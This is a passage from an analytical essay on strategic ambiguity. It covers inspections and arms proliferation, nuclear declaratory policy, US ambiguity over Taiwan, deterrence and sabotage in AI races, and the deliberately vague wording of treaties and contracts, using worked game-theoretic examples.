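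A state can also keep its rivals uncertain about the capabilities it already has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes conditions under which inspections make things worse, contrary to the usual view that such ambiguity is dangerous and inspections build trust. In the model, a small state decides whether to try to build advanced weapons and, later, whether to admit inspectors. A big power then decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only a target it thinks is probably unarmed.

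If the big power can always see whether a small state is armed, an unarmed state invites attack from every opportunist, so it has a strong reason to build weapons. If it refuses inspection, some opportunists hold off in case it is armed. This doubt gives it part of the protection of weapons without the expense.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, and that attacking an armed opponent reduces that gain by 4. The big power loses 1 if it leaves an armed small state in peace, or 6 if the small state is a reckless type that might share its weapons with terrorists. The chance that the small state is reckless is 5%, and a weapons programme succeeds 80% of the time. If nobody can see the weapons, the programme is worthwhile for the small state only when the chance of attack is at least 40%.

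With full disclosure, the small state always starts a programme and ends up armed 80% of the time. With no inspections, the chance of attack settles at 40%, the level at which an ordinary small state is indifferent between building and not building. To attack that often, the big power must attack whenever its gain exceeds 1, and it breaks even at a gain of 1 when there is a 40% chance that the small state is armed. Refusing inspection therefore halves the chance that the small state is armed, from 80% to 40%.

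In this example, every type of big power is better off not knowing whether the small state is armed. Hawks and doves lose nothing, since neither would have used the information. Opportunists can no longer pick out unarmed targets, but they gain more from facing fewer armed ones. The small state spends less on weapons but is attacked more often, 40% of the time instead of 28%, because some opportunists attack an armed state they would have left alone had they known. Baliga and Sjöström find that in some cases ambiguity helps the big power and hurts the small state that practises it.

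The result depends on the cost of the programme. If it is expensive enough, the small state would stay unarmed even under full inspection, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If it is cheap enough, the small state will very probably build either way, and opportunists prefer inspections. Costless messages can then partly reveal which type the big power is. Opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves both send conciliatory messages to discourage the small state from building. This fails if too many of the big powers sending conciliatory messages are hawks, because the small state then arms anyway.

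Doubt also depends on states with weapons staying quiet about them. In the model, they stay quiet because disclosure would make the big power suspect them of being the reckless type. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, may have a related motive, since an open declaration could bring sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East.

By the late 1990s, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle this, but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought that would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, citing the weapons. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two adversaries, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were growing strong. Iraq looks much like that country,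 because doubt about its weapons may have deterred Iran but gave the United States a reason to attack.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A government that feared sabotage or attack might deter rivals by leaving them unsure how advanced its military AI was, and might then feel less need to build more. But an AI company makes money by selling its capability, so pretending to have a capability is a poor substitute for having it. Baliga and Sjöström leave out benefits, such as prestige, that exist only if others know about the weapons, and note that their result would fail if those benefits were large.

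### What rivals know about each other's progress

Knowing a rival's position can also change how much care a developer takes in a race to build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. For each team, its own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

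Suppose two teams know their own and each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can draw level by cutting its own safety to *s* − *L*. Drawing level is worth *s* − *L* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader stays in front only if *s* − *L* is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), so its safety can be at most *L*/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%, and it rises as the lead shrinks.

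The model also covers cases where teams know only their own capability, or no team's capability, not even their own. With two teams, it gives the following chances of disaster. In the first and third columns of figures, capabilities range from 0 to 1, so a team can make up any deficit by cutting safety. In the second, they range from 0 to 3, so capability matters more.

| What teams know | Range 0–1, full enmity | Range 0–3, full enmity | Range 0–1, half enmity |
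|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 15% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 30% | 42% |

The top row is the safest, which fits the surprising finding Armstrong and colleagues highlighted, that information raises the danger. But secrecy between real developers can't produce the top row, because each still sees its own test results. They can only choose between keeping those results private (the second row) and disclosing them (the third). Disclosure doubles the danger in the second column of figures but reduces it by a quarter in the third, because a leader that learns its lead is wide can be careful, while one that learns its lead is narrow takes less care.

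Armstrong and colleagues fix in advance what each team can see. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) says that later work, including a 2024 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, does the same. Ding instead lets a laboratory decide what to reveal after it finds verifiable evidence that its AI model is dangerous. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also some evidence that the laboratory is ahead. Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding adds that public records are not enough to establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

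Suppose that 70% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival will speed up after a warning only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 2 and any other laboratory's by 1. Sending a warning raises the sender's payoff by 1.1, minus a reporting burden that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 40% of warnings. Advanced laboratories warn 6% of the time, because they have more to lose, and the others warn 14% of the time. Half of the laboratories that warn are therefore advanced, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

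If a government subsidy doubles the value of a warning to 2.2, the warning rates double to 12% and 28%. The rival now speeds up after 80% of warnings, so it accelerates four times as often. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories. An official who checked only the accuracy of the warnings and the mix of laboratories sending them would miss the increase in racing.

Warnings can still be worth having. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its decision to warn shows that the protection outweighs the added danger from a faster rival. A subsidy weakens this evidence, because the laboratory might warn for the money. Ding also finds that adding a narrower confidential channel makes each public warning much less likely to provoke a rival. A developer could then give the details of a flaw to the people who need to fix it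 and tell its competitors less.

Delay in observing a rival causes a different harm by making it more tempting to break an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms agree to pace their research, but they can see what a rival has built internally only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

Rivals may also be unsure what the technology itself will do, but this does not necessarily push them towards racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the front-runner's chance of winning if both sides pause as depending on its lead divided by the uncertainty about the technology, so a given lead helps less when the technology is less predictable. That chance falls from 88% when the uncertainty is half the size of the lead to 62% when it is twice the size.

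### Miscalculation during a long unclear period

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that uncertainty about capabilities could lead states into conflict. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, Kreps means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone" before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have, what they intend or what they would fight over. Progress in AI is harder to observe than missile numbers because it sits in private data, code and computing clusters. A state that can't tell defence from offence assumes the worst and may decide to strike before it falls behind. Kreps compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union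 went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty about each other.

Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than a long, ambiguous approach. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, considers speed itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety to stay ahead. As an example, he says companies had cut the time they allow for outside testing of new models from many months, in some cases, to days or weeks.

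Kreps states openly that the case for speed assumes governments and rival companies can follow progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. Most of the reassurance comes from this visibility, which a slower race could also have. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave each side less time to correct a mistaken belief about the other. Kreps also concedes that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may be at a disadvantage. Kreps suggests small verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use.

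Kreps and Armstrong and colleagues worry about different disasters, which is why their advice about secrecy seems opposed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer that learns its rival is close behind takes less care with its own system. In Kreps's account, a government that can't see how close its rival is may imagine the worst and attack. Disclosure could make an attack less likely but a disaster from carelessness more likely, so it matters exactly what a developer reveals. A developer can demonstrate restraint by showing that a safeguard is in place or that a training run has stopped, but publishing a model's scores shows a rival how much it must do to catch up.

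## What nuclear declaratory policy shows about ambiguous threats

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when it would use a weapon or take another grave step. Nuclear-armed states differ widely in how precise they make theirs. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. China pledged "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances" in a 2019 white paper excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). In 1996 the US defence secretary, William Perry, warned that the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" but declined to say what it would be. American officials call this calculated ambiguity. In *Why the United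 States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan discusses both American statements and argues against relying on calculated ambiguity.

### Vague about where, or vague about whether

Suppose a challenger can choose a provocation of any size *x* from 0 to 10. It gains *x*, and loses 20 if the defender retaliates. If the defender is certain to respond to anything above 5 and to nothing smaller, the challenger chooses 5 and gains 5. If the challenger instead sees a 30% chance of a response to any provocation, its expected loss from each is 6. This uniform risk deters provocations smaller than 6 but not larger ones, so the challenger's best choice is now 10.

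Uncertainty works better if the perceived chance of a response rises with the size of the provocation, *x*. To stop a provocation, that chance must exceed *x*/20, or five percentage points for each unit of size.

| Perceived chance of a response | Provocations stopped | Challenger's best choice | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% above 5, otherwise none | Above 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% at any size | Below 6 | 10 | 4 |
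| 3% per unit of size | None | 10 | 4 |
| 10% per unit of size | All | No provocation | 0 |

A defender can produce the last row by drawing an exact red line, always enforcing it, and keeping its position secret. If the challenger thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a provocation of size 3 has a 30% chance of crossing it and one of size 8 has an 80% chance. This defender is clear about what it will do but not about what will trigger it. The flat 30% comes from a defender who may or may not act, with the same probability for any provocation.

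Sagan argues that deterrence does not need uncertainty, contrary to the common view. A challenger holds back when the harm it expects from retaliation, weighted by how likely it thinks retaliation is, exceeds the gain from attacking, so a more certain response can make up for a milder one. In the example, conventional retaliation that did 12 units of harm and that the challenger considered 90% likely would have an expected harm of 10.8, enough to deter every attack. A state with strong enough conventional forces can therefore promise never to use nuclear weapons first and still deter non-nuclear attacks.

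### The warnings to Iraq and the commitment trap

James Baker, US secretary of state during the 1991 Gulf War, coined the phrase "calculated ambiguity" and believed the policy had kept Saddam Hussein from using chemical and biological weapons. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation in December 1990, but his letter to Saddam of 9 January 1991 warned that Americans would "demand the strongest possible response" if Iraq used such weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or attacked coalition members through terrorism.

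Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons, and the former head of its military intelligence later said that Saddam's advisers had told him the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. But Iraqi forces set fire to the oil fields and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, so the letter failed to prevent two of the three acts it listed. Sagan adds that the Iraqi account was convenient for Saddam because it made him look like a victim of nuclear threats and gave his commanders a better reason for restraint than his own fear of losing power. Baker had been much clearer about that danger, telling Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would also aim to eliminate the regime. This specific, non-nuclear threat may have been the only one that deterred Iraq.

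American officials also found it hard to stay ambiguous. Vice President Dan Quayle told an interviewer that he could not imagine Bush choosing nuclear weapons, then quickly added that one never rules options out. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command was too definite in the other direction, telling reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction.

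Sagan's main objection is that even a vague threat changes what the president who made it later feels obliged to do. A threat deters because the other side expects the president to lose face by not carrying it out. If deterrence fails, the fear of losing face pushes the president to act, which Sagan calls the commitment trap. As an invented example, suppose a nuclear threat cuts the chance of a chemical attack from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of a nuclear reply to such an attack from 5% to 50%. The chance of nuclear use then rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, even though chemical attacks are half as likely.

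Kennedy is Sagan's best example of the trap. In September 1962 he warned only that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba. After they did, he told his advisers that "last month I should have said that we don't care", but that because he had objected, doing nothing would increase the risks. Bush's record fits the theory less well. He did not carry out any dramatic new threat after the oil fields were set on fire, and he ended the war with Saddam still in power. A leader who has privately decided not to act can apparently avoid the trap, but may make it worse for later leaders. Bush and Baker revealed the decision in their memoirs, and Sagan expects future presidents to threaten more explicitly so that nobody suspects them of bluffing too.

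### What the United States and China now declare

In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that met their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If such a state used chemical or biological weapons, the administration threatened a conventional response, much as Sagan had recommended. More generally, it said it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances". The first Trump administration kept that phrase in 2018 but added that it could cover "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* recounts. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use pledge in 2022 and rejected it. TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* quotes the administration's policy,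 which kept nuclear weapons available to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

No formal review has followed. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good". According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, he has since confirmed that current policy will not change. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) supports keeping the option of first use, on the grounds that varied adversaries call for a flexible deterrent.

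The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) points out that, by design, American officials will not know what counts as an extreme circumstance until they face one. In 1991 Bush had already decided what he would do and kept it secret, so a leak could have ruined the threat. Under the extreme-circumstances policy there is no secret decision to leak, but officials can't predict their own decisions either.

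China's pledge is far more precise, and includes an unconditional promise not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. The doubts are about whether China would keep it in a war. Breaking the pledge carries no agreed penalty, and China could fire first with the same missiles it says it keeps for a second strike. It has also built hundreds of missile silos in recent years, which sceptics find hard to reconcile with the white paper's claim that it keeps its capabilities at a minimum. It is also unclear how China would treat a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Inspectors who counted the silos still could not verify China's intentions, but storing warheads away from missiles would make a sudden first strike harder and the pledge more believable.

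### Deterring two sides over Taiwan

The United States hopes its ambiguity over Taiwan will restrain both Beijing and Taipei. Benson's *Constructing International Security* describes an early version in a 1954 treaty, in which the United States promised to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The last phrase left open whether the United States would fight for small islands just off the Chinese coast, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist forces were skirmishing with the Communists. The Eisenhower administration worried that a firm promise would let Chiang drag it into a war. Benson calls this problem moral hazard, meaning that a party takes more risks when someone else protects it from the consequences.

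Thomas Schelling objected that a visible loophole weakens a threat. Benson replies that this objection ignores the party being protected. He treats an ambiguous commitment as a probability, *p*, of intervention.

A simple version with invented payoffs shows how a single probability of American intervention, *p*, can restrain both governments. China gains 10 from attacking if the United States stays out and loses 20 if it intervenes, so China attacks only if *p* is below about 33%. Taiwan gains 10 from declaring independence with American help and loses 10 without it, so Taiwan declares only if *p* is above 50%. At 40%, neither acts. But if Taiwan lost only 4 by declaring without help, it would declare whenever *p* was above about 29%, and any *p* low enough to restrain Taiwan would lead China to attack.

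*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* drops the assumption that both governments know the odds of American intervention. Cautious governments that don't know the odds may each plan for their own worst case. If the chance of intervention could be anything from 10% to 90%, China would plan on 90% and Taiwan on 10%. In the model, China is deterred as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan keeps up its own defences as if it would not. The result depends on both governments being pessimistic. Brookings (2026) published the opposite view of how ambiguity affects Beijing, arguing that it now encourages miscalculation by obscuring American resolve when China has both the means and the incentive to use force.

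A clear but conditional promise might also restrain both sides. The United States could promise to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack and to stay out if Taiwan declared independence first. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020) makes a similar argument. Most deterrent alliances have set conditions. Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally, Benson counts 139 that promised help only if an outsider started the conflict, 74 that promised it whatever happened, and 46 that left open whether to intervene.

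A conditional promise works only if people can tell who started the fight, which was difficult around the offshore islands in 1954. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* lists questions that a clearer American promise would now have to settle, including whether a blockade or "gray-zone" pressure (coercion short of open war) would trigger it, and how the United States would respond.

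It is hard to tell whether ambiguity has worked. China has not invaded and Taiwan has not declared independence, but both had other reasons for caution. Wang (2025) used 20 years of surveys in Taiwan to examine the concern that a clear American commitment would encourage unrealistic expectations of help and calls for independence. Such surveys can't measure what Chinese leaders expect, which is the other half of the problem.

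American presidents have also struggled to keep to the policy. When a reporter asked Joe Biden in May 2022 whether he was willing to get involved militarily to defend Taiwan, he answered "yes", and the White House quickly said that nothing had changed. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, such remarks are unlikely to matter, because nobody would search them for clues about American resolve during a crisis. But the speaker's own side may look back at them. In October 1962, Kennedy's secretary of state quoted the president's September warning back to him as a reason to act.

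### Threatening a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a similar system of deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate its rivals. Rivals would sabotage the project to prevent this, and the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking a data centre. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states agree on a ladder of increasingly severe steps, build data centres far from cities and let rivals verify how they use them.

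The nuclear doctrine relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this difference matters with a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Suppose a nuclear first strike brings a loss of *I* whether or not it succeeds, wins a prize *V* with probability π, and brings damage *D* if it fails. It is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed needs a prize above 12, and one that is 10% likely to succeed needs a prize above 910. Each side can therefore make waiting safe for both by protecting its ability to strike back. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting isn't safe in this way because the winner becomes so dominant that the loser can't strike back.

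James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI would overturn nuclear deterrence in this way. A nuclear-armed state could use decoys, randomise its movements and keep critical systems off networks, and no attacker could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, and the leaders of a state that falls behind in AI agree with him, they have much less reason to resort to sabotage.

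Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM has no clear red line. An incoming nuclear missile is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. They call this a "salami slicing problem". The earlier example of a secret red line shows how serious it is. A challenger that tries a provocation of size 1 has a 10% chance of crossing the line, which is a poor bet if it tries only once. But if nothing happens, it learns that it can safely repeat provocations of that size. Ten provocations bring a total gain of 10. Allowing for the 10% risk that the first brings retaliation, the plan is worth 7.1 on average. A defender can prevent this only by responding to the running total, which means tracking many small advances.

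Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than research in which AI assists people. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to intervene. The distinction is clear in principle, but a laboratory could deny having crossed the line if it kept a few people to approve its AI systems' experiments. Rivals would then have to judge how much those people decided.

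Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This evidence has the same weakness as Iraq's restraint in 1991, because rivals might have left the grid alone anyway. If the threat does deter cyberattacks, it may also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would risk a nuclear response if it sabotaged an American AI project through a cyberattack.

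Hendrycks and Khoja argue by analogy that laws restrain people effectively with loose words such as "reasonable". But that word becomes clearer as courts publish decisions on what is reasonable, and no court does this for rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on continuing talks instead, and they accept that a threshold like "AGI" is too vague to shape anyone's expectations. If talks failed, mild sabotage would signal to a rival that it had gone too far, but the rival might take it for the start of a larger attack.

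In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks such misreadings are likely enough to create a "hair-trigger" balance, in which each side scrutinises the other's progress for a danger that has no obvious threshold. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many steps, with no single moment that would justify an attack.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the more conventional recommendation that the United States deter theft of its AI models and attacks on its AI infrastructure by threatening sanctions or other responses. The government would write a detailed, largely classified policy for its own use and a public version that was "deliberately less specific". Officials would then know what they had decided, which should help them speak consistently. But if the classified policy were much milder than the public warning, a leak would expose the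 bluff, as the memoirs did after 1991.

### What a rival can see

A threat against an AI project also works only if whoever makes it can detect the forbidden activity in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are easier to track than the algorithms and designs that may matter just as much.

| Object of interest | What outsiders can observe | What they may miss |
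|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | Shock waves that reach distant seismic stations | The weapon's design |
| Warheads | Silos, submarines and bombers | How many warheads are in storage |
| Data centre | Buildings, heat, power supply and chip purchases | Which models run inside |
| Training run | Heavy use of computing power | Its purpose and the resulting model's abilities |
| Better algorithm | Little, unless the developer publishes it | How much computing power it saves |

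Observers can raise false alarms or miss real advances. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss an advance that needs few chips, as happened in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a cheaply developed model, R1. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear technology because nuclear programmes use distinctive facilities for a narrow range of purposes, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Checking one therefore means looking closely at the other, including at commercial secrets.

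### Why promises of restraint are different

Every deterrent threat includes a promise to leave the other side alone if it complies, and that promise is weaker when the side making the threat can't reliably see who has complied. In the example where retaliation causes a loss of 20, suppose a forbidden AI project has a 30% chance of being sabotaged and a permitted one has a 20% chance, because spies may mistake it for a forbidden one. Breaking the rule then raises the risk by only ten percentage points, which adds 2 to the developer's expected loss instead of the 6 it would add if permitted projects were safe. The threat now stops only violations worth less than 2 to the developer. A vague red line has the same effect if developers can't tell which projects are safe.

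Doubt also weakens a promise much more than a threat. A threat can still deter a rival that sees only a 30% chance of it being carried out, as the flat gamble did for every provocation below 6. But in the stag hunt described earlier, holding back was worthwhile for a developer only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would do the same. A developer that has promised restraint must also keep to it even where its rivals may be unable to see. And since a careful listener may assume the strongest reading of a vague threat but the weakest reading of a vague promise, wording that makes Beijing cautious over Taiwan would give a rival AI developer little reason to slow down.

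Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is close to a no-first-use pledge for sabotage. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and each would make its own systems resilient enough to survive an attack. The pledge would need careful wording, because it could be unclear whether "pre-emption" includes cutting off a rival's supply of chips, and a cautious rival would assume it does not. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for other confidence-building measures.

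A state with powerful AI might fully intend to keep a promise and still be unable to guarantee that its AI would act accordingly, a difficulty that China's nuclear pledge does not raise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that such a state could reassure others by writing respect for their sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to make systems follow their specifications, and researchers have yet to solve several of the technical problems in proving to another country that a system has a given property.

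## How vague wording helps parties reach an agreement

Rivals may settle for a vague text because some of them would refuse to sign a precise one, because they disagree about the rule, or because nobody yet knows what the right rule is. Often all three reasons apply, but they lead to different outcomes. Research can help when nobody knows the right rule, but it seldom resolves a dispute over who should bear the burden.

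### Agreeing on words instead of terms

Constructive ambiguity is wording that each signatory can read in its own way. After the Six-Day War of 1967, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel takes this to mean some of the territories. Arab governments take it to mean all of them, a reading that the French version partly supports. The Council passed the resolution unanimously, and probably would not have if the text had specified either meaning, but the dispute over the land continued for decades.

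Diplomats have many drafting techniques for resolving differences. Bellinger (2016), in *Climate Change Agreements*, introduces a paper by Sue Biniaz, long the US State Department's top environmental lawyer, whose title refers to punctuation "and 30 other ways" of resolving differences in climate talks. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) groups the main techniques into vague words, options and caveats. A firm treaty might require a state to destroy 1,000 tons of a chemical. A softer one might require it to destroy "substantial quantities", to make efforts to destroy 1,000 tons, or to destroy them unless doing so would harm its national security. A state that destroys 500 tons has broken the firm treaty, but it can argue that it has complied with any of the softer versions.

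Negotiators hope that soft wording will get them at least part of what firm wording would. This is hard to test because they usually use soft wording for the commitments states will find hardest, and states might have done little about those even if the wording had been firm. Linos and Pegram avoided this problem by studying a text whose drafters had almost no chance to match the wording to the difficulty of each commitment. In 1991, fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, the public bodies that investigate abuses and advise on laws. A working group of four privately drafted a set of design principles, which the meeting adopted without debate on the last day and the UN General Assembly later endorsed unchanged. Whether a safeguard got a "shall" or a "may" was largely accidental. For example,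 several features of Latin American ombudsmen got a "may" or no mention because hardly anyone in the room knew about them.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries gave its institution. The Paris Principles firmly recommend eight of these, softly recommend nine and omit five. Before the meeting, the firmly and softly recommended safeguards were about equally common, and experts later rated them equally hard to introduce. The table gives the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard.

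| Type of state and wording | Founded before the Principles | Founded after |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracy, soft | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian, firm | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian, soft | 64% | 44% |

The rises are only marginally significant, but the fall from 64% to 44% is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures compare different countries, though, which may have differed in other ways. Comparing safeguards within the institutions founded after 1991 avoids that problem and shows a similar pattern. In authoritarian states, the estimated chance was 81% for a firmly recommended safeguard and 42% for one the Principles omit. In democracies, the figures were 73% and 60%. A soft recommendation did no better than an omission in either group.

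According to Linos and Pegram, an authoritarian government wants credit for having a human rights institution but fears a powerful one, so it supplies the features that critics can easily check and skimps on the rest. Politicians in Chile, which had emerged from dictatorship in 1990, openly relied on the soft terms. When the country designed its institution, a minister argued that it did not need the power to hear individual complaints because the Principles did not treat that power as indispensable. A UN representative objected that every other such institution in Latin America had it.

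A vague clause can be worse than a weak one when exact clauses beside it draw effort away. The effect of the firm wording is more striking because the Principles are not binding. The finding about soft wording may apply less well to other agreements, because governments had little part in drafting the Principles and might try harder to honour a vague phrase they had negotiated themselves.

### Why an exact text is harder to agree

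Soft wording may still be worthwhile if it brings in states that would otherwise stay out. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have set up institutions sooner if the firm terms had been more flexible. In most of the other absent states they studied, civil war, brutal dictatorship or isolation would probably have prevented this however the text was worded. The gain from wider membership also depends on what the members do. Suppose six states out of ten would sign an exact rule and each would make 10 units of effort. A vague text that all ten sign would do better only if each made more than 6 units of effort.

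*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows why states can find it harder to settle exact terms when they can enforce them. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can cheat on the chosen deal. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in, and both go without the benefits of a deal in the meantime.

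If neither state thinks the deal would last, there is little point in holding out for better terms, or in bargaining seriously at all. If both expect it to bind them for decades, even a small advantage in the wording is worth a long fight. Suppose the better deal gives a state *g* more each year than the worse one, going without any deal costs the two states *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, and both discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. When they don't settle at once, the average delay in years is

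*g* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*)).

With *g* at 1 and both costs at 5, the delay averages one year if the states discount the future at 10% a year, two years at 5%, and five years at 2%. The states argue longer the more they care about the future, which is also what makes the deal enforceable.

Vague wording can shorten negotiations by reducing what a state stands to lose by giving in. If a clause that each side can read its own way halves *g*, the five-year delay falls to about 2.4 years. However, this may only postpone part of the disagreement until the parties dispute what the clause means. An expiry date can also speed up agreement, since Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits are temporary. It lets states keep exact terms, but also gives them less to lose by cheating.

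The model allows only two possible deals and has other equilibria in which the states settle faster, but some history fits it. In the world trade talks of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Arms control also fits. While the Soviet Union refused inspections in the 1950s, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, treated arms talks mainly as a contest for public opinion. The two governments bargained seriously in the early 1960s over nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance. Later, when satellites made it possible to check limits on missiles, they argued over which missiles to count.

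Fearon therefore predicts that when states think monitoring is infeasible, they will discuss how to make it feasible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, gives a related explanation for vague agreements. It traces weak, face-saving institutions to social pressure on governments that still disagree about whether to create them. When governments quickly sign a declaration at an AI summit, they may therefore have found common ground, or they may have signed because none of them expected to give anything up.

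### Gaps that the parties leave on purpose

Economists used to explain gaps in contracts mainly by the difficulty of writing everything down and the limits of foresight. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argued that a gap can be useful even when the parties could easily fill it. When the parties cannot prove some of the conduct they care about to an outsider such as a court, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if they could prove it.

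In an invented example, a government supplies a company with computing power and wants serious safety testing in return. The government's engineers can tell whether the testing is serious, but no court could. The company moves first. The table gives the company's payoff and then the government's.

| The company's testing | Full supply | Half supply |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 5, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Slack | 8, 1 | 4, 2 |

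If the contract fixes the supply of computing power, the company gains 3 by testing slackly rather than seriously, whatever the level. The government would know this and fix the supply at half, so the company would get 4 and the government 2. If the contract instead specifies only "appropriate" computing power, the government can choose the level after seeing how the company tests. It prefers to give full supply after serious testing and half after slack testing. The company therefore tests seriously, which gets it 5 instead of 4, and the government gets 6 instead of 2.

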